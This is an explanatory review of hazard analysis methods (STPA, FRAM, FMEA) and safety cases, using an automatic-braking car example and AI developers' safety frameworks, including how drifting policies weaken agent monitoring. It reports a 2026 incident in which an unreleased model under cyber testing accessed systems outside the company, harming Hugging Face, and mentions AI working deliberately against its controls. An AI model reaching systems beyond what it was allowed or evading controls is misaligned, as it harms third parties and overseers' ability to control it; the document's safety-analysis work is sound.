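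Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have someone responsible for a job without naming them in public documents. But if a safety case relies on somebody pausing a model in time, a reviewer needs to know who that person is and what information reaches them. As the STPA part of the study suggests, even a correct command to stop an agent may come too late if the decision procedure or the feedback is slow.

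Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to find hazards that arise from ordinary variation when nothing has failed. The analyst describes each activity by its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, and links it to the activities its output affects. The analyst then asks what happens if several activities are near the poor end of their acceptable range at once.

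Suppose a person steps out 18.5 metres ahead of the example car, which is travelling at 50 km/h. The detector misses her for five frames, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, and slightly worn tyres reduce the deceleration from 8 to 6.5 m/s². The car would still stop in time with any one or two of these problems, but with all three it needs about 21 metres and hits her at about 21 km/h. A team that checked each part against its own limit could approve all of them.

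For the AI developer, the most important link between safeguards is policy. The same policies shape how employees use the agent, what the agent may do, how staff review its code and how others monitor it. If staff relax each rule slightly for a sensible reason, such as too many false alerts, all four safeguards weaken together, although on paper they still look like separate layers of protection. Replacing the model can cause a more sudden mismatch, because the monitoring may still be tuned to the old model.

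FRAM is meant for observing how people really work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents about how people are supposed to work. The method also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not suit an AI system that deliberately works against its controls. It treats technology as varying little, an assumption the team had to drop for AI agents. The team used language models to suggest scenarios, and warns that this may have skewed which scenarios it considered.

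It is therefore unknown whether this drift happens in practice. To find out, Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers regularly report figures such as the time from an alert to an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. Developers would publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

### The 2026 incidents as a test of the boundary

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed systems outside the company during internal cyber testing. The best-known incident, in July 2026, affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes it as one of a recent spate of incidents involving AI agents. The harm to Hugging Face did not come from its using the model.

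A team analysing each deployment would have had no product to examine. A team starting from severe outcomes would have done somewhat better, because developers measure models' ability to attack computers. Clymer and colleagues' approach can also cover internal use, including tests in less secure surroundings. But a break-in at one company could cause far less than billions of dollars in damage, so a team that listed only catastrophes might have left it out.

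OpenAI's own rules also gave deployment a large role. The *Preparedness Framework* requires a developer to reduce the risks of a High-capability model before deploying it, but requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies its systemic risk assessment to models released externally and, in some cases, to models used internally. After the incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities.

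Analysing the organisation comes closest, because the organisation includes the testers and their tools. But the two published analyses would probably have missed the harm to Hugging Face. Mylius excludes work done before deployment and counts only the AI company's losses. Carlucci and colleagues study internal deployment and define losses from the developer's point of view, although they note that this appears to understate the stakes for society. Both analyses would therefore count an intrusion into another company mainly by its effect on the developer.

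In the first step of STPA, a team could add outside organisations as stakeholders, with the loss "other people lose control of their data or computers". A matching hazard would be "an agent under test can reach computers outside the test environment". The developer can control whether the agent can reach those computers, but not how secure they are.

The team should also look for hazards in activities that seem less dangerous. OpenAI explained in August that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The incident, however, happened during a cyber test. Concentrating on the riskiest work is reasonable, but a team that sets priorities before looking for hazards in every activity may leave dangerous activities until last.

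### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities emerge as models improve, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

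The initial guidelines have three headings: technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. According to The Indian Express, they include checking training data, strengthening sandboxes, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitoring agents live, with an automatic pause. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

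None of the headings concerns hazard analysis, and neither OpenAI's introduction nor the newspaper's summary names a method for it. The summary mentions a "safety analysis" to be done before red teams use partly trained models to attack the company's own systems, but does not explain how to do one. The proposal therefore seems to be mostly a list of measures. This would be like filling in "Measure" in the example car's hazard log and leaving "Hazard" and "Person harmed" blank. A reviewer could check that the records are tamper-proof, but not whether there are enough measures.

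OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and says it is working on a framework to codify them, so it may add a method. It also had good reason to introduce obvious protections after an incident without waiting for a long analysis. But measures chosen in response to one incident are likely to work best against a repeat of that incident.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. OpenAI also considers it responsible to run frontier training without live internet access, which would remove much of the hazard of agents reaching other people's computers during training.

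The reviews include training and testing within the boundary, which answers part of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues. However, they warn against separate safety cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others. For example, a model that learns to exploit flaws in its training tasks may do the same when employees use it for real work. A single hazard log covering all three stages would help reviewers notice this.

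The log should also name who can move a model back to an earlier stage. OpenAI was willing to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but withdrawing a model that people already rely on is a harder decision, and the safety case should establish in advance who will make it.

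## Whether an analysis can be shown to be complete

A team can finish a hazard analysis method and still miss a hazard. The published analyses of AI companies would probably have missed the harm to Hugging Face, although the analysts worked through their methods step by step. A list of hazards can be "complete" in more than one sense, and a safety case should make clear which one it relies on.

### Three meanings of "complete"

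| Claim | What would refute it | Whether a safety case can support it |
|---|---|---|
| The team filled in every cell of the method | An empty cell, such as no entry for late braking | Yes, a reviewer can check |
| The team found every foreseeable hazard | A hazard that a competent team could have thought of at the time | Partly, with evidence about the search |
| The team found every hazard | Any hazard that comes to light later | Only in simple, closed environments |

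A full worksheet is easy to check, but it is weak evidence that the analysis is complete. A reviewer can confirm that the example team applied every STPA type of unsafe control action to every command, but the team chose the commands and contexts, and it may never have considered the vehicle behind.

A team that claims to have found every foreseeable hazard needs a criterion for what counts as foreseeable. Wheelchair users are easy to foresee because they are common on city streets, but electric scooters would have been much harder to foresee in 1995. Most of the standards require something like this when they refer to "credible" hazards or causes. A team can support its claim with evidence about its process, analysts and reviewers, but a single obvious hazard that it missed is enough to refute the claim.

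The safety case's top goal is that the automatic braking is acceptably safe, which is true only if the hazards missing from the list add no more than a tolerable risk. The list can therefore omit a trivial hazard without making that claim false. A careful search is not enough, however, because a hazard that nobody could have foreseen can injure a pedestrian as badly as an obvious one. The team also needs evidence of how much risk the missing hazards add.

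Kaas argues in *Assuring AI safety* that a claim that an AI system is safe can count as knowledge, not just belief, if it is supported by a well-structured argument and "defeasible" evidence, meaning evidence that later information can overturn. On this view, a team can be justified in relying on its hazard list today and still have to withdraw the safety claim when a new hazard appears.

### The argument from open environments

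A city street is an open environment, which means that designers cannot fix or list in advance what the system will meet there. The argument that nobody can show a list of hazards to be complete for such an environment has four premises:

1. Whether the car's behaviour is hazardous depends on the context.
2. Nobody can list every context that the car will meet in an open environment.
3. A team finds a hazard only if it considers a context in which the hazard arises, or describes the hazard broadly enough to cover that context.
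4. The team cannot rule out that some context it has not considered contains a new hazard.

It follows that the team cannot show that it has found every hazard. The list might happen to be complete, but nobody would know.

The dependence on context is hard to dispute, as the examples of hard braking show.

The claim that nobody can list every context is also well supported for streets, because they change after the analysis and are full of people who react to the system. *An AIC-based approach for articulating unpredictable problems in open complex environments* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) mentions a food-delivery robot that rolled through a crime scene in Los Angeles after a cameraman lifted the police tape for it. Its designers might have thought of tape as an obstacle, but probably not of a bystander lifting it. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) argues that automation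 and AI in an open context lead to emergent complexity, which makes the assurance process itself uncertain, particularly for the hazards that ISO 21448 covers, where nothing has malfunctioned. The claim can be false in a closed environment. A robot arm in a locked cell might meet only a few dozen situations, and a team could list them all.

Analysts can avoid the third premise by describing hazards broadly enough to cover every context. For example, at any moment a car brakes as hard as the situation requires, less hard or harder. That list is logically complete, and it covers wheelchair users, electric scooters and vehicles that nobody has invented yet. Leveson and Thomas's claim that the four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete" is true for a similar reason. But a list this broad does not tell engineers what to build or test. They still have to work out in which situations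 the car brakes too weakly, and they can again miss contexts. Broad wording is still useful, because if H1 refers to "a person" instead of "a pedestrian", a newly discovered case falls under an existing requirement.

The last premise can be true even if no hidden hazard exists, and it doesn't depend on how serious one would be. The argument therefore defeats the claim that the team has found every hazard, but not the claim that any missed hazards add little risk.

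### How feasible hazard analysis is for AI

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) think realistic hazard analysis is feasible for an AI system with a specific function, because analysts can anticipate hazards from that function and its environment. For a large language model, analysts would have to consider every function and every environment. Limiting a system to a specific function can also remove hazards. For example, a program that gives medical advice never needs instructions for making chemical weapons from its underlying language model, so its developers can block requests for them.

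Standard methods may still suit AI systems poorly, because these systems can cause harms that traditional systems do not, such as stereotyping people or helping criminals clone voices for extortion. Bloomfield and Rushby call for research into new methods. Meanwhile, they suggest that analysts ask how an incompetent or malicious person would behave in a similar situation. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from the people who talked to it. In less than a day, malicious users trained it to produce racist posts, and Microsoft had to shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby think this hazard should have been anticipated.

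Imagining a bad driver would help the example team too, since bad drivers brake late and overlook people at dusk. But a team that only imagined bad drivers could miss errors that people do not make. Even a bad driver knows that someone in a wheelchair is a person, so the team might never suspect that the detector performs differently on wheelchair users.

Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise developers who concentrate on the AI model and neglect the system around it. Such developers may overlook malicious use, or warn of "existential risk" without tracing how the harm would occur. Often they have no explicit functional requirements to check the system against. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in the social setting of both.

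Their main remedy, which does not depend on a complete list, is to assume that the AI will sometimes fail and surround it with layers of simpler "guards", at least some of them conventionally engineered. In one example, a self-driving car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency backup, which does not need to identify the object, detects an obstruction and brakes hard. Similarly, if the example car had a radar that triggered braking for any solid object close ahead, it might stop for a wheelchair user even though the training images included none.

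Such a guard protects against unforeseen causes of a hazard already on the list, but not against hazards missing from it. A team that hadn't thought of H2 could add the radar and make H2 worse, because the car would also brake for harmless objects. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards may intervene too often and too crudely. They propose a set of guards, each for one narrow kind of situation, such as dense traffic or motorway driving, and a detector that selects the right one. This should reduce needless braking, but someone has to list the situations, and that list can also be incomplete.

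*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2026, looks for the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for autonomous AI systems. These causes leave gaps that developers would have to close to reach the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. The paper proposes extending conventional assurance methods and combining the extensions in one framework. Burton and colleagues expect this to go only "some way" towards reducing the gaps, which is realistic if nobody can show that a hazard list is complete.

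### What comparisons of methods have found

If one method found everything that the others found, a team could use it alone. Few controlled studies have tested whether any method does. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner asked 21 students at the University of Stuttgart to derive software safety requirements with fault trees, FMEA and STPA. The students worked in three groups of seven on a train-door controller, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots about other aircraft. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system, with two hours of training and two hours of analysis per method.

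| Method | Average share of all reported requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA produced significantly more requirements than the other two methods but took significantly longer. The students found all three about equally easy to understand and use. The results come from only nine group reports, three for each method, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. The measures also count requirements without considering their importance, so ten minor ones would count for more than one that prevents deaths.

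Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", but it probably does not show how much each method missed. The three shares add up to 100%. If two methods had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total, the shares would add up to more. So either no two methods found the same requirement, which seems unlikely, or the total includes duplicates. In that case, 44% is STPA's share of everything the students wrote down, and STPA did not necessarily miss the other 56%.

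Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, measured the overlap between the hazards found by the two methods. They analysed a collision-avoidance system much like the example car's, which uses radar and a camera to detect obstacles, warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Only 13 were common to both, so the combined list had 30.

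Sulaman and colleagues conclude that FMEA and STPA deliver similar results. The two methods found similar numbers of hazards, but 17 of the 30 hazards came from only one of them. A team that used FMEA alone would have missed nine, and a team that used STPA alone would have missed eight.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of what both methods missed. STPA found 13 of FMEA's 21 hazards, or 62%. If it found the same proportion of all hazards, the total would be:

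22 ÷ (13/21) ≈ 36

This would leave about six hazards neither method found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. For hazards, the result is probably too low, because both methods tend to find the obvious ones. Both analyses also started from the same description of the system, and the calculation cannot account for anything the description left out.

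The difference between the two lists may have come from the analysts rather than the methods, because one researcher carried out the STPA and another carried out the FMEA. They did judge some dangers differently. In the FMEA, faulty object detection has a severity of 3 out of 5 and a risk priority number of 18 out of 125, tied for second-lowest among the 21 entries. In the STPA, a missing object-detection signal is rated catastrophic because it can lead to a collision. For a team building a pedestrian detector, this disagreement matters more than whether the total is 21 or 22. Identifying the overlap between the lists also required judgement, and a second researcher found a match that the first had overlooked.

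*A controlled experiment on component fault trees* avoids part of this problem by having the same 18 participants, from industry and academia, use both ordinary fault trees and a newer variant on avionics tasks. The number of correct solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods. But the participants were building models rather than searching for unknown hazards. Analysts using the same method can also get different results, as the two teams studied by Walsh and colleagues did. Changing the analysts may alter a hazard list as much as changing the method, though there is too little evidence to compare the two effects precisely.

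### Language models as analysts

A language model can cheaply supplement human analysts, but the published results depend heavily on which model the researchers used and how much a person guided it.

The oldest studies concern models from 2023. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* first appeared in April 2023 and was last revised that December, so its view that every step of STPA needs expert knowledge is based on early versions of ChatGPT. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton used ChatGPT and Google's chatbot around early 2024, when Google renamed the latter from Bard to Gemini. They guided the models interactively through examples from healthcare and aviation, and their exploratory findings were encouraging.

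The models did worse without guidance. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from 2025 or earlier carry out STPA and FRAM by themselves. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept better to the requested format, but neither model applied systems thinking or built on its own earlier answers. Failing to build on earlier answers is a serious weakness in STPA, where each step uses the results of the one before. If a loss scenario does not belong to any unsafe control action on the list, nobody can trace it to a hazard.

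*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes using a language model for parts of STPA while people make the important decisions. The researchers want hazard analysis to become routine for ordinary software, whose developers rarely have the time or training for it. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to analyse a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. The analysis listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and the model and a human supervisor merged the hazards into 50. Finding hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

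These numbers measure how much a model can produce and don't show whether the result is complete. Reducing 1,159 hazards to 50 means most entries were near-duplicates, and a person who spent two minutes checking each of the 1,159 would need almost 39 hours. Some of the 50 describe missing safeguards, such as the lack of a central dashboard, rather than dangerous states. Hong and colleagues say they would not otherwise have anticipated the hazard that the chatbot may recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. However, they designed controls for three other hazards instead, concerning personalisation, monitoring and consent. People still have to decide which hazards on a longer list matter, and hikers exposed to dangerous conditions would probably have chosen differently.

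*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a more tightly controlled process. The model first expands a short description into a fuller one with requirements, which engineers review. It then suggests hazards, using safety documents that the software retrieves for it. In a small trial on a manufacturing system where people and machines work together, the hazards were better and more clearly structured than those from an off-the-shelf model, and the process took less expert effort than workshops. The list was still less complete than one by experts alone. The description gives no date or model name, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

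Two other papers for the 2026 symposium look at further uses. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether careful prompting can support the early stages of a HAZOP for a portable water production system. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compares a model's hazard analyses and safety requirements with those of experienced engineers. Engineers are a more useful baseline than another model because the model would assist or replace them.

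None of the studies with a known date used a model from 2026, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do. A better model would probably find more hazards, but it could not show that none were missing. Running the same model twice is a poor substitute for a second analyst, because both runs are likely to overlook the same hazards.

### What can stand in for proof

A team that cannot prove its analysis complete can still collect evidence that it has not missed much. An obvious first step is to apply a second method. On the collision-avoidance system, adding STPA to FMEA lengthened the list of hazards by more than 40%, although a second person using FMEA might have added as many. It therefore seems best to have different people use different methods and start from different descriptions of the system. The overlap between their lists is informative only if they finish them before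 seeing each other's work. A small overlap suggests that many hazards are still missing. A second analysis adds considerable work, since Sulaman and colleagues estimated that their two analyses took about the same time.

An independent reviewer can help in a similar way. A reviewer who reads the finished list first will probably judge its entries rather than look for missing hazards. The example team could instead give her the function F1 and the operating context, ask which hazards she expects, and only then show her its list.

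#### Prompts for unforeseen scenarios

Prompts can direct attention to things that neither the team nor the reviewer would otherwise consider. Al-Shareefy and colleagues developed an eight-step series of questions for systems in open environments, starting from an unsafe behaviour and the systems that contribute to it. The analyst then asks what each system controls directly (the brakes, for the example car), what it can only influence (the driver's attention), and what it cannot affect but must take into account (the low sun).

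Al-Shareefy and colleagues tried the questions on a camera-based system that detects other aircraft. An earlier team had described the operating environment by weather, type of aircraft, time of day and region. The questions produced 104 factors, including several that the earlier team had not considered, such as the sun's position relative to the camera, birds, drones and the angle at which the other aircraft is flying.

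This shows that the questions can prompt new ideas, but the comparison favours them because the earlier team had analysed the problem only briefly. Each step ends when the system's architect judges that nothing is missing, so the method relies on the judgement that a reviewer would want to check. Al-Shareefy and colleagues treat the most frequent factors as the most influential, and the least frequent as possible sources of surprise. A factor's frequency may simply reflect how the analyst writes, so a team should not use it to set priorities.

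#### Monitoring for missed hazards

Once the car is on the road, monitoring can reveal hazards that every analyst missed. The car cannot report a pedestrian whom it failed to detect, so the manufacturer needs signals that do not depend on the detector. For example:

- The driver brakes or swerves hard while the detector reports an empty road.
- The driver presses the accelerator while the car is braking automatically.
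- An insurer reports that another vehicle hit the car from behind after it braked.

An engineer compares each event with the hazard log. If an entry already covers the event, the team can use the event to help estimate how often that hazard occurs. If not, the team adds an entry, works out which requirements and goals in the safety case the new hazard affects, and looks for similar hazards. For example, if a driver swerves around a wheelchair user on a supposedly empty road, the team could discover the gap in the training images before anyone is hurt.

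Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a second layer of checks for such early warnings, in addition to the layer that intervenes in immediate danger. Somebody also has to act on the warnings. Hong and colleagues examined their monitoring design for the hiking chatbot and found nothing to ensure that an operator would check the dashboard regularly, or keep checking it after too many notifications.

The records can also give some evidence of how much risk lies outside the list. If the last 3,000 events all matched existing entries, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such events involve an unlisted hazard. This holds only if the signals pick up unlisted hazards as readily as listed ones, and only while the car, its software and the streets stay much the same. The figure also measures how often unlisted hazards occur, not how much injury they cause, so a rare one could still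 be the most deadly.

With monitoring, people are exposed to a hazard before anyone discovers it. Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider learning from failures suitable for systems whose failure would be irreversible, although they think early warnings and near misses could still be useful for them. For the example car, the manufacturer could begin with a small fleet, which limits the number of people at risk but slows discovery. Suppose a hazard appears once in a million hours, and each car drives 300 hours a year. A fleet of 1,000 cars would take more than three years, on average, to encounter it once. A fleet of a million would encounter it almost every day. The manufacturer should therefore decide before the wider release who can restrict or switch off the automatic braking, and on what evidence.
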